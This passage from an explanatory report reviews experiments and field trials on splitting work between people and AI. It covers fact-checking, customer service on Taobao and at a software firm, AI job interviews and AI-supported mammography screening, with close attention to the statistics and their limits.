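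In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements and saw the AI's probability for every one. When that probability was 50%, no better than a coin toss, people were right 62% of the time. When it was below 33% or above 69%, people would have been right more often if they had followed the AI's answer. The best rule was therefore to let the AI decide those statements alone and give people the rest.

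The second stage tested this on about 2,000 new people, who judged 40 statements each under different arrangements:

| Arrangement | Correct |
|---|---|
| People alone | 68.9% |
| People see the AI's probability for every statement | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| Split, and people see no AI advice | 74.7% |
| Split, and people see the AI's probability | 74.9% |

Once the AI had handled the statements it was confident about, its advice on the rest raised accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance. This makes sense, because people were left with the statements the AI was unsure about. But if a person has to make every decision, perhaps because the law requires it, AI advice is well worth having, since it raised accuracy by 3.5 points.

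People used the confident advice badly mainly because they trusted themselves too much. Of the statements that participants in the first stage rated as certainly false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that curing this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while getting people to give the AI's information its proper weight would add only 0.1. (People also spent less time on a statement when the AI was confident.)

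Professionals may make different mistakes. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes the abstract of an earlier experimental study in which radiologists gave too little weight to the AI's information and ignored its overlap with their own. The study gave much the same advice, recommending that most cases go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and only rarely to a radiologist with AI help.

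In an August 2026 update, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how the results would change with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model from mid-2026, with web access. The best split would send people 13.9% of the statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o. This split would get 86.7% right, compared with 86.4% for the AI alone. The gain is 0.4 points when calculated from unrounded figures, so people would have to judge about 35 statements for each extra correct answer. Few firms would pay for that unless mistakes were expensive. If people decided every statement with Sol's advice, they would get only 83.0% right.

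These figures assume that people would respond to Sol's probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's in 2024. The participants were also amateurs, and a professional fact-checker would probably add more. But Sol's score understates its accuracy, because the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of the 20 apparent errors that the researchers checked.

### What other experiments found, before and since

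Most earlier experiments gave people AI advice on every case. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences in standard deviations to compare experiments with different scoring systems. People with AI did 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either people or AI alone, whichever did better.

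The outcome depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. The combination beat people by 0.46 where they were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 where the AI was better. In one experiment, people identified 81% of birds correctly and an AI identified 73%, while together they reached 90%. For spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was again right 73% of the time but people only 55%, and together they got 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

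They found losses when people chose between fixed options and gains when people created something, such as a text or an image, although the gains could be due to chance. Only three of the experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that most of the AI systems were classifiers, which sort cases into categories, and that the experiments came before today's leading language models.

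In the best-known early experiment with a language model, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and co-authors gave tasks to 758 management consultants in May and June 2023, and let only some of them use GPT-4. On tasks that suited the AI, consultants who had it finished 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced better results. On a business problem that the researchers chose because it was beyond the AI's abilities, consultants with AI were 19% less likely to reach the right answer. Many of them evidently couldn't tell that they should do this task without it.

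The research did not appear in a peer-reviewed journal until March 2026 (Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute, *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust*, 2026). By then the AI it tested was three years old, so the experiment doesn't show which business problems AI gets wrong now.

Newer models haven't changed the overall pattern much. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find experiments with generative AI and extract their data. In 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, people with AI did 0.53 better than people alone. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Results were better where people and AI had divided the work, although Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this is only a correlation. They included only peer-reviewed papers, so this update probably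 still lags well behind current models.

By contrast, in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working with GPT-4o outperformed GPT-4o alone. They improved even on questions that the AI could not solve by itself, which they could not have done by merely copying its answers.

People may also do better once they have had a chance to learn when the AI is wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that most of the studies overlooked features that help people learn, such as telling them whether their answers were right. Studies that gave this feedback had somewhat better results. Explanations from the AI were associated with gains when people also got feedback, and with losses when they didn't. These are again correlations, but a support desk could easily tell its staff which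 of their refund decisions turned out to be wrong.

### Counting the time spent on checking and rework

The refund example results in 22 errors if nobody checks the AI's 700 decisions before they go out. If an employee has to check them all, automation saves much less labor. Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025) build a theory of the firm around this problem in *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy*.

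In the model, workers solve the problems they know how to solve and pass the rest to experts, whose time is more expensive. AI can either do a task itself or extend what a worker can do. Its capability is the range of tasks it can attempt, and it makes confident mistakes at a separate rate. People have to spend time finding and correcting those mistakes, and they can only find mistakes in subjects they know. So an AI that attempts more tasks doesn't necessarily save more labor, because people also have more of its work to check.

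Let *t* be the time a person needs to do a task, *v* the time to check the AI's attempt, *r* the time to redo a bad one, and *q* the share of attempts that are bad. In this simplified model, automating the task and checking every attempt saves labor only if *v* + *qr* is less than *t*.

Suppose an employee needs 6 minutes to answer a customer and 8 minutes to repair a bad AI answer. For a delivery question, checking takes 1 minute and 5% of the AI's answers are bad, so the employee spends an average of 1.4 minutes on checking and repairs. For a disputed warranty, checking takes 5 minutes because the employee has to read the whole file anyway, and 20% of the answers are bad. The average is then 6.6 minutes, so it would be quicker for the employee to write the answer.

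Xu and colleagues find that when AI takes over workers' tasks, the firm should hire fewer but more knowledgeable workers, because they have to recognize the AI's mistakes and because passing problems to experts is expensive. When AI assists workers instead, the firm can hire people who know less. A manager who automates the easy work and fills the remaining jobs with cheaper, less experienced people would go against the model in both decisions.

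Xu and colleagues assume that the AI's output always needs human checking, which is too strict for cheap, reversible decisions.

### What a firm needs to know before it splits the work

The AI's confidence has to be calibrated, meaning that about 95% of the answers it gives a 95% probability are right. A firm can test this on past cases with known answers by grouping them by the AI's probability and calculating the share the AI got right in each group. If the shares don't match the probabilities, the firm can correct the probabilities, as Agarwal and colleagues did.

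The AI's accuracy depends on how the firm gets the probability from the model. When the researchers calculated it from the likelihoods that GPT-4o assigned to the words "true" and "false", the AI was right on 73.3% of statements. When they asked the model to state a probability, it was right on 67.5%.

Even if the AI is well calibrated, the firm also has to know how well people do on the cases it would give them. Suppose the support staff made no errors on the 700 easy claims but got 25% of the 300 hard ones wrong. Alone, they would make 75 errors and the AI would make 67. Giving the AI the easy claims and the staff the hard ones would lead to 7 + 75 = 82 errors, which is worse than either alone. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) proves more generally that, without further information about how the two parties' predictions relate, no rule that actually uses both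 is guaranteed to avoid this outcome.

The cost of a mistake determines how much accuracy is worth paying for. Suppose that staff get 5% of all claims wrong, as in the earlier example, and that each claim takes $3 of an employee's time. On the 300 hard claims, the AI is wrong 15 percentage points more often than people are, so a person is worth paying only if a mistake costs more than $20 (15% of $20 is $3). Below that, the cheapest choice is to let the AI decide everything, even though this produces three times as many errors as splitting the claims between AI and staff. This calculation covers only the firm's costs, and may leave out the cost to a customer who is wrongly refused a refund.

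Different mistakes can also have different costs. If paying a false refund claim costs $20 and refusing a genuine one costs $100 in lost business, the AI should refuse only when the chance that the claim is genuine is below one in six. It should therefore still pay a claim that is 80% likely to be false.

In medicine, the type of mistake to be avoided can determine whether AI should be used before or after the specialist. *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz, 2025) describes research by Dai and Singh, which found that AI works best as a first filter for low-risk patients, where it prevents unnecessary treatment, and as a second opinion after the specialist for high-risk patients, where it reduces missed diagnoses. For some patients in between, the best choice was not to use AI.

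All these numbers change when the mix of cases changes. If the shop starts selling a complicated new product and the AI is unsure about 500 claims instead of 300, the staff have two-thirds more work, but they notice the change. The problem is worse if the AI remains confident about claims it often gets wrong. Suppose 100 of its 700 confident claims now involve the new product and it gets 30% of those wrong. Its errors on the 700 rise from 7 to 36, while the employees, who see only the other 300 claims, notice nothing unusual. The firm can recalibrate the AI only if someone has been working out the right answers to a random sample of the claims it decides alone.

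## Assistant or autonomous agent: field experiments in customer service

Most experiments on dividing work between people and AI have used volunteers who judge statements, reviews or images. In customer service, researchers have studied AI assistants and AI agents with real employees and customers. The main evidence comes from an assistant at a software company in 2020–21, an assistant on Alibaba's shopping site Taobao in early 2024, and an agent on Taobao in August 2024. All three systems are old by the standards of late 2026.

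### An assistant for technical support

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) followed 5,172 people who answered technical questions by chat for a company that sells business software. Most of them worked in the Philippines and helped small businesses in the United States, and a typical chat lasted 40 minutes. An AI assistant suggested replies and links to technical documents, and workers followed 38% of the suggestions on average. The assistant used GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. The assistant's maker had trained the model further on the company's past chats and had marked which ones came from the best workers.

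The company chose at random who got the assistant only in a pilot with about 50 workers. Outside the pilot, workers on the same team got it at different times because the company could train only a few people a week. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared how workers' results changed after they got the assistant with how results changed over the same months among workers without it.

With the assistant, workers solved 15% more problems per hour, or about 2.3 instead of 2.0. The share of problems they solved and customers' satisfaction hardly changed, so on average workers got faster without doing worse work.

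Less skilled and less experienced workers gained about 30%, while the best gained almost nothing. Workers with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as those with more than six months' experience who did not. The assistant was passing on the habits of the company's best workers, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that companies may need to pay those workers for supplying the examples. The quality of the best workers' chats fell slightly, yet they followed more of the assistant's suggestions over time, perhaps because accepting an adequate reply is easier than writing a better one.

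Some workers seem to have learned from the assistant. It occasionally broke down for minutes or hours, and workers who had used it for three months still handled chats faster during these outages than before they got it. Workers who had used it for one month showed little sign of this. The estimates are noisy, and only workers who had followed the assistant's suggestions closely showed the improvement.

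The assistant saved the most time, about 14%, on moderately rare problems, compared with about 10% on the most common ones. Even new employees know how to handle common problems such as password resets, so help with those saves less time. The assistant also saved less time on the rarest problems, probably because it had few examples to learn from.

The job also became more pleasant. Customers wrote in a noticeably friendlier tone, and their requests to speak to a manager fell by almost a quarter, from about 6% of chats. Workers with less than six months' experience left at a rate about 10 percentage points below the normal 25%. The evidence for this last result is weaker, because the company may have given the assistant to people it expected to stay.

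Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that the company could have handled the same number of problems with 12% fewer work hours. They had no data on whether the company cut jobs or changed wages. Managers thought bonuses had gone up, but they also said companies often raise targets when too many workers reach them.

### An assistant on Taobao

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial in which Alibaba chose at random which customer service workers got its AI assistant. The trial ran from January 23 to February 19, 2024, and involved 5,940 workers with less than a year in the job. They dealt with returns, refunds and similar problems, and often had two or three chats open at once. The assistant used Alibaba's Qwen language models and showed 2,895 of the workers a suggested diagnosis of the customer's problem and a proposed solution.

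On an average day, a worker with access to the assistant used it in 29% of chats, and 18% of workers with access never used it. Ni and colleagues therefore estimate two effects. The effect of access is the difference in outcomes between all workers who had the assistant, whether or not they used it, and those who didn't have it. The effect of use is how outcomes would change if a worker went from never using the assistant to using it in every chat.

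| Outcome | Effect of access | Effect of use |
|---|---|---|
| Time to identify the problem | −7.9% | −27.6% |
| Length of chat | −1.1% | −4.1% |
| Customer rating (1 to 5) | +0.04 | +0.18 |
| Share of ratings that were 1 or 2 | −1.2 points | −5.4 points |
| Repeat contact within three days | no change | no change |

The second column is roughly the first divided by 0.25, because access raised use from zero to about a quarter of chats in the statistical comparison. This calculation is right only if the assistant makes no difference when workers ignore it. Ni and colleagues checked the workers who never used it and found no clear change in their results. The effect of use applies only to workers who take up the assistant when offered it, and might differ for workers forced to use it.

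The effect of access is the relevant one for a manager deciding whether to buy an assistant, and it was small. The 1.1% saving is about five seconds in a typical chat of about eight minutes. The saving was much smaller than in technical support partly because the Taobao assistant helped only with the opening part of the chat, and because the workers already had a searchable library of standard replies.

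Ratings improved, but customers were just as likely to come back with the same problem. About 38% of chats led to a repeat contact, and the data rule out that access to the assistant changed this rate by more than about half a percentage point. Alibaba kept the same rules about what workers could offer throughout the trial. An assistant can help a worker explain sooner and more politely why a refund is late, without making the refund arrive any faster.

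The assistant also led customers to write shorter messages, send fewer photos and reply more often with just "okay" or "thanks". Workers who used it replied about 5% faster over the whole chat, and were still faster at the end, when the assistant was no longer making suggestions.

Workers didn't always use the assistant the way they said they did. In a survey of 834 workers five months later, 67% said they tended to follow its suggestions at busy times, but according to the chat records, they used it slightly less when they had more chats open.

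### Did the assistant make the best workers worse?

Ni and colleagues divided the workers into fifths by their customer ratings in the four weeks before the trial. They then estimated the effect of access on each group:

| Earlier ratings | Change in rating | Change in repeat contact |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | +0.81 | none |
| Second fifth | +0.19 | none |
| Middle fifth | +0.08 | none |
| Fourth fifth | none | none |
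| Top fifth | −0.28 | +0.9 points |

("None" means that the estimate was small enough to be chance.)

Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted the way top workers juggled several chats. When these workers used it, they spent more time in other chats and took about 9% longer to reply. Their customers were also more likely to come back within ten minutes. When top workers left a chat, about half the time it was to diagnose a problem in another one. Ni and colleagues found little evidence for other explanations, such as harder cases, worse suggestions or too much trust in the AI.

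But part of this pattern could be luck. Workers received about 37 ratings each in the four weeks before the trial, and individual ratings vary so much that chance alone would typically move a worker's average by about 0.3 points. The highest-rated workers were therefore partly good and partly lucky, and their ratings would tend to fall in the next four weeks even without AI, while those of the lowest fifth would tend to rise.

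A comparison with the top fifth of the control group would solve this, because those workers were just as lucky. Ni and colleagues say that randomization provides this comparison. However, the calculation they describe adjusts for each worker and each day, and doesn't seem to allow the top fifth of the control group to decline on its own. If it doesn't, the table exaggerates both the gain at the bottom and the loss at the top. The evidence about handling several chats at once could have the same problem.

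A small decline among the best workers is still believable, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues found one too. The estimates of the Taobao assistant's average effects don't have this problem, because they compare everyone who had access with everyone who didn't.

### An agent that runs the chat itself

In August 2024, Alibaba tested an AI agent that wrote to customers directly. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied 647 workers and 680,676 chats from that month. For the first two weeks, everyone worked as usual. From August 15 to 31, 302 randomly chosen workers supervised the agent while the other 345 kept handling every chat themselves.

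The agent identified the customer's problem, asked questions and followed Alibaba's standard procedures to solve it. It could take only simple, standardized problems, which made up 5.8% of chats. A human supervised each of these chats, usually while helping other customers. Alibaba's software labeled chats the same way for both groups of workers, so Wang and colleagues could compare similar chats between the groups.

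| Chats | Length of chat | Rating | Repeat contact within seven days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those the agent could take (5.8%) | −16.8% | −0.412 | no clear change |
| Those left to people (94.2%) | −1.8% | +0.091 | no clear change |
| All | −3.2% | no clear change | no clear change |

On the chats it could take, the agent saved time but annoyed customers. It may well also have left slightly more problems unsolved. Wang and colleagues estimated that the rate of repeat contact rose by 2.3 percentage points, which could have been chance. When they repeated the analysis using each worker's hourly results instead of daily ones, the rise was 2.5 points and probably not chance.

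The improvement on chats left to people is a spillover, an effect of the AI on work it doesn't handle. It kept ratings from falling overall, because a gain of 0.091 points on 94.2% of chats adds about 0.09 points to the average, while a loss of 0.412 points on the other 5.8% subtracts only about 0.02.

### Where the time was saved

The same weighting suggests that most of the time saved came from chats the agent never touched. Suppose 1,000 chats would each take eight minutes without the agent. The agent can take 58 of them, and making those 16.8% shorter saves about 78 minutes (58 × 8 × 0.168). Making the other 942 chats 1.8% shorter saves about 136 minutes (942 × 8 × 0.018), nearly two-thirds of the total.

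This weighting is approximate because the two kinds of chat may differ in length and the percentages come from workers' daily averages, not from individual chats. The savings add up to 2.7% of chat time, while Wang and colleagues' direct estimate for all chats is 3.2%. The 1.8% is also uncertain, since anything from about 0.4% to 3.2% would fit the data. At the low end, most of the saving would come from the agent's own chats.

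Chat time also differs from labor, because a supervisor may spend only a few seconds on a chat that the agent finishes alone, however long it lasts. The agent's chats probably account for a larger share of the labor saved than of the chat time saved. Wang and colleagues don't report how many hours of work the agent saved, or whether its supervisors could have handled more customers.

The paper attributes the spillover to workers paying more attention to their own chats. Workers who supervised the agent left their own chats less often and spent about six seconds less per chat attending to other customers. The time saved was about nine seconds per chat (1.8% of eight minutes), so those six seconds could account for most of it.

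It doesn't explain the better ratings nearly as well. Workers were normally away from each chat for about 200 seconds, so six seconds is a 3% reduction. In the records from before the assistant trial, a 3% shorter absence went with a rating less than 0.01 points higher, whereas the spillover was 0.091 points. Either the workers' attention improved in ways that the records don't capture, or something else raised the ratings.

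Pay is one possible explanation. Workers earned a fixed amount for each chat left to people, multiplied by a quality bonus. For chats the agent could take, Wang and colleagues describe only payment by volume. If those chats carried no quality bonus, workers had good reason to put any spare effort into the chats left to people. The spillover in ratings was also smaller in the hourly analysis, at 0.058 points.

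### When a person takes over from the agent

A chat could pass from the agent to its supervisor in three ways. One monitoring program flagged requests beyond the agent's abilities (a technical escalation), and another flagged signs of frustration or distrust (an emotional escalation). The supervisor could also step in before either program flagged the chat.

In one example chat from Wang and colleagues, a customer had paid 653 but was refunded only 598. The AI agent replied that the refund had gone through and that there was no problem. The person who took over found that a service fee was missing from the refund and sent the rest.

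Wang and colleagues matched 11,069 of the agent's chats with similar chats that people in the control group had handled from the start. They matched on the type of problem, the customer's history, the worker's past results, and how upset and urgent the customer's first message was.

| What happened | Share of the agent's chats | Length of chat | Rating | Repeat contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical escalation | 44.1% | +21% | no clear change | no clear change |
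| Emotional escalation | 8.6% | +50% | −0.93 | +6.0 points |
| Supervisor stepped in | 12.3% | +10% | −0.52 | −3.2 points (could be chance) |
| No escalation | 35.0% | −48% | −0.86 | no clear change |

(Wang and colleagues report changes in the logarithm of chat length as if they were percentages. This hardly matters for small changes, but the 64.6% reduction they give for chats without an escalation is really about 48%. The table converts all four figures. On the same basis, the overall reduction of 16.8% is about 15.5%.)

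Nearly two-thirds of the AI agent's chats ended up with a person, and in all three of those groups the chats took longer than if a person had handled them from the start. All the time saved came from the 35% of chats that the AI agent finished alone.

The chats without an escalation also account for about two-thirds of the total fall in customer ratings when each group's fall is weighted by its share of chats. Emotional escalations account for less than a fifth. Customers gave the agent much lower ratings even though they were no more likely to come back with the same problem. Wang and colleagues suspect that customers disliked its style of communication. Neither program raised an alarm and no supervisor stepped in, so an unhappy customer can evidently go through a whole chat without showing it.

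These four comparisons could be biased because only workers' access to the agent was randomized, and each chat's group depended on what happened during the chat. Customers in the emotional group became frustrated by definition, while many of their matches, though similar at the start, probably stayed calm. Some of the 0.93-point fall may therefore reflect customers who would have been hard to please anyway. In chats without an escalation, the bias probably goes the other way. Those chats went smoothly enough to raise no alarm, so the customers were probably easier to please than their matches, yet they still gave the agent lower ratings.

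### Why late handovers fail

An alarm that detects frustration goes off only after the customer is frustrated. Customers in the emotional group seem to have had an average of six or seven exchanges with the AI agent before a person took over, compared with about three in technical escalations. (These are rough estimates based on the average number of exchanges after the handover and their share of the whole chat.) By then, the customer has explained the problem several times and has little patience for explaining it again.

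Workers who took over after an emotional escalation also seem to have tried less hard than those who took over after a technical one. They sent 8.9 messages on average, compared with 10.0, although they took slightly longer to reply. Wang and colleagues had a language model grade the messages and checked a sample of its grades against human ones. By the model's grades, 44% of workers took the initiative after an emotional escalation, compared with 58% after a technical one. Workers also asked fewer useful questions and offered worse solutions after emotional escalations, but showed just as much empathy. Wang and colleagues think that workers gave up because the chat seemed beyond saving, which psychologists call learned helplessness.

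That may be right, but nobody asked the workers why they sent fewer messages. It might have been because the agent had already collected the details, or because angry customers left sooner. The difference in effort is also fairly small compared with the difference in ratings, so the frustration that built up before the handover probably lowered ratings more than the missing message did.

When supervisors stepped in on their own initiative, they acted much earlier, while customers were only moderately annoyed. Ratings still fell by 0.52 points, but the problem was no more likely to recur, and perhaps less likely. After stepping in, supervisors put in about as much effort as workers did after a technical escalation. This suggests that timing matters more than whether a person or a program starts the handover, although supervisors may have picked chats they thought they could save.

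A company could try handing chats to a person sooner, for example when a customer asks the same question twice. This would save less time, because people would take over some chats that the agent could have finished. But emotional escalations were only 8.6% of the agent's chats and took 50% longer than normal, so the company would lose little time by giving those customers a person from the start, if it could recognize them early enough.

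Newer agents may be better at this. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) describes a language-model system that questions customers and decides where to send them. In tests with invented cases, more than 90% of its handovers were correct, and it made more than 90% of the handovers it should have made. But when software graded the conversations, its grades matched those of human graders only about 60% of the time on qualities such as empathy and frustration, compared with 76–92% on more objective criteria. The Taobao alarm had to detect frustration, and real customers are probably less predictable than invented ones.

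Alibaba could also have given the agent's chats to full-time supervisors, who might notice trouble sooner. Wang and colleagues point out that this would lose the spillover, since these supervisors would have no other chats to improve. The supervisors would also spend their days with customers the agent had already disappointed, and could gradually lose touch with ordinary cases. The trial didn't test this.

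### What the two Taobao trials can't settle

For the company as a whole, the agent looks at least as good as the assistant. Across all the chats of the workers who had each system, the average customer rating rose by 0.04 points with the assistant and by a statistically unclear 0.06 with the agent. Chats became 1.1% shorter with the assistant and 3.2% shorter with the agent. However, the agent lowered ratings by 0.41 points on the chats it could take, while using the assistant raised them by 0.18.

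Neither comparison is a fair test, because Alibaba never randomly gave some workers the assistant and others the agent. Workers averaged about four months in the job in the assistant trial and about a year in the agent trial. The assistant helped mainly with refunds, while more than half of the agent's matched chats were about payments and only about 12% were about after-sales problems. The systems also differed, and Alibaba counted repeat contacts over three days in one trial and seven in the other.

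The control groups may also have differed. Alibaba gave the assistant to all its workers on February 20, 2024, so the August control group may have used it in some chats. In that case, the second trial partly measured what an agent adds for workers who already have an assistant.

The agent's limited role in 2024 matters most for anyone deploying one now. If a newer agent took half of all chats and customers disliked it just as much, it would lower the average rating by about 0.2 points before any spillover. To make up the loss, human workers would have to raise ratings in the other half by about 0.4 points, more than four times the improvement in the Taobao trial.

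## Handing AI a whole step: job interviews and breast screening

The Taobao agent handled a few simple chats from start to finish. A firm can instead substitute AI for workers at the same step in every case and leave the other steps, including the final decision, to people. Two large randomized trials have tested this, one with job interviews in the Philippines and one with breast cancer screening in Sweden.

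### An AI that interviews applicants

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) reports on an experiment that ran from March 7 to June 7, 2025, at PSG Global Solutions, a company that recruits staff for other firms. The applicants wanted entry-level customer service jobs that paid about $280 to $435 a month. Of 70,884 applications, 67,056 were eligible, and a computer randomly assigned these to three groups. The AI was to interview 40,103 of them and a human recruiter 13,557. In the other 13,396 cases, the applicant could choose between the two.

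The AI interviewer is a voice agent that turns the applicant's speech into text, uses a language model to write the next question, and reads it aloud. It told applicants at the start that it was an AI and that a human would make the decision. It followed the same guide as the recruiters, with up to 14 topics such as commuting, work experience and career goals, and could ask follow-up questions. A full interview took 10 to 20 minutes. Applicants then took a half-hour test of English and analytical skills, and a recruiter reviewed the interview and test scores before deciding whether to make an offer.

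An earlier version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2025), gives these results as shares of all applicants in each group:

| Outcome | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | +12% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | +18% |
| Still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% | +17% |

The AI group received more offers, even counting the interviews that failed in ways a human interview could not. The system broke down in 7% of the AI's interviews, and in another 5% the applicant refused to go on talking to an AI.

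The AI interviews improved retention only because they led to more people starting work. Of those who started, 82% in both groups were still there a month later, though a month is a short time to judge them by.

Jabarian and Henkel found no decline in the productivity of the people hired. The evidence for this is thinner than for the rest. Zhao and Wei (2026), in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, point out that only some of the hires had performance records, and that the three measures of productivity covered different sets of workers. Within those records, there was no meaningful difference between the groups. (After the study ended, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at PSG. The company supplied the data but had no role in the analysis.)

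### Did recruiters get better information?

Jabarian and Henkel attribute this to "controlled variance". Recruiters have the same guide but use it differently, so two equally good applicants can have very different interviews. The AI keeps to the guide while responding to what each applicant says. The recruiter who makes the decision can then compare applicants more easily, because less of the difference between two interviews comes from the interviewer.

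The transcripts partly support this. The median AI interview covered nine topics, compared with five for the median human interview. But the AI's average was only 6.8, because many of its interviews ended early. The AI was therefore consistent mainly in interviews that got properly under way.

Clearer information can lead to more offers if recruiters only make them to applicants they expect to be well above average. A patchy interview leaves recruiters unsure, so they assume most applicants are closer to average, and fewer clear the bar. In a simple model, applicants' suitability follows a bell curve and the bar is one standard deviation above the average. If the recruiter's information has a correlation of 0.74 with true suitability, 8.8% of applicants get an offer, compared with 9.7% if the correlation rises to 0.77. A small improvement in information could therefore account for the whole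 increase in offers.

However, recruiters relied less on the interview score and more on the language test after an AI interview, rather than treating the AI interviews as more informative. Among applicants who came to a recruitment office, a one-standard-deviation rise in the interview score was associated with a 9.1 percentage point higher chance of an offer after a human interview, but only 4.4 points after an AI interview. With statistical controls, the figures are 10.0 and 7.1. Recruiters may not have learned yet how good the AI interviews were, or they may have trusted their own impressions too much.

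A few of the extra offers may also have gone to applicants whom a recruiter would have dismissed during the interview. Recruiters ended about a quarter of their interviews early because the applicant didn't meet some requirement, such as living close enough to the job, while the AI did so in about 7% of its interviews. Continuing with more of these applicants accounts for some of the AI's wider coverage.

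Recruiters had also conducted the human interviews they judged, but had taken no part in the AI ones. They might be more generous about interviews they didn't conduct. A fourth group, in which recruiters judged each other's interviews, would have separated this effect from that of the AI interviewer. Generosity alone should have made the extra hires worse, but 73% of applicants who accepted an offer after an AI interview started the job, compared with 69% after a human one.

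### Applicants liked the AI, but offers took longer

Given the choice, 78% of applicants picked the AI, probably in large part because it was available at any hour. The procedure may also have nudged them, because the AI called applicants who didn't choose in time, explained how it worked and asked which interviewer they wanted.

Applicants who chose the AI scored slightly lower on tests than those who chose a person. According to Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring*, later research with the same company found that offering the choice benefits firms and highly skilled applicants but disadvantages less experienced ones.

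In a survey, applicants assigned to an AI interviewer and those assigned to a human were about equally willing to recommend the company. Applicants found the AI less natural to talk to, but fewer reported gender discrimination after an AI interview (3.3%) than after a human one (6.0%). Only 14% of the people invited completed the survey, so those with strong feelings may be overrepresented.

The AI reached applicants sooner, but recruiters then took longer to decide. Among people who applied remotely and eventually started work, the median time from interview to offer was 6.7 days after an AI interview and 2.6 days after a human one. The time from application to first day at work was 22 days with an AI interview and 19 with a human one. These figures measure elapsed time, so recruiters may have spent longer working on each AI interview, or they may just have waited longer before reviewing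 the recordings.

Jabarian and Henkel estimate that a human interview costs $2.48 at Philippine wages and an AI interview costs $1.30, plus $10,000 to set up the system. At those prices, the AI pays for itself after about 8,500 interviews. If an AI interview costs $3.03, the system never pays for itself at Philippine wages. At high-income wages, where a human interview costs $6.37, the $1.30 AI pays for itself after about 2,000 interviews.

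These estimates include the interviewer's time but not the extra time a recruiter needs to review an interview they didn't conduct. The median AI interview lasted 9.6 minutes. A recruiter who listened to all of it would save almost no time. Skimming the transcript could save most of the time, but the recruiter might miss something.

### An AI that decides how many radiologists look

In many breast screening programs, two radiologists read every mammogram (breast X-ray). The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether AI could decide which mammograms need only one radiologist. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual two radiologists, according to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026). It enrolled women in 2021 and 2022, so its AI is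 older than the one in the interview experiment.

The AI, a commercial program called Transpara, gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest. The AI also marked suspicious areas on the images, so it both assisted the radiologists and replaced some of the second readings.

Lund University, which helped fund the trial, and other institutions in Sweden worked with researchers abroad on the final results, which Gommers, Hernstrom and colleagues (2026) published in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Together with the trial's earlier results on detection and workload, they look like this:

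| Outcome | Two radiologists | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Sensitivity | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | | 44% fewer |

Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening finds, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it correctly clears. Detection rose without many more false alarms. In the trial's first analysis, which covered 80,033 women, 1.5% of each group had a false positive, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*. The program called back 2.2% of women screened with AI for further tests, compared with 2.0% of those screened without it.

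Interval cancers are cancers found between screening rounds, or within two years of the last one, after screening failed to find them. They are a good check on whether removing a reader led to missed cancers. The rates correspond to about 82 women in the AI group and 93 in the other. A difference of 11 could easily be chance, and the true effect could be from about 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. "Noninferior", meaning not worse by more than a margin set in advance, is therefore the right description. *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, a press text published by ecancer, overstates the result by presenting the 12% difference as a reduction caused by AI.

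Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. So without AI, most of the extra cancers would probably not have been diagnosed within two years. Some would have been found at a later screening, when they might have been harder to treat. Others might never have caused harm. Doctors call detecting these cancers overdiagnosis, but they count toward sensitivity like any other cancer.

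In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel argues that the benefit looks genuine because most of the additional cancers were small, invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes. That is a good reason to think early detection helped, but only much longer follow-up could show whether fewer women die.

The 44% fall in the number of readings implies that about 12% of women in the AI group had two readers. If every woman had had only one, the number of readings would have halved. Radiologists probably saved less than 44% of their time, because the second readings they skipped were mostly of images that looked normal, which are quick to read.

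MASAI can't show how much each of the AI's two roles contributed to the results. Sorting the mammograms explains the lower workload, but it is less likely to explain the extra cancers found, because one radiologist would normally find fewer cancers than two would. The AI's marks on the images probably helped radiologists find them, so a hospital that bought only the sorting might not find 29% more cancers.

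### Why the German study is weaker evidence

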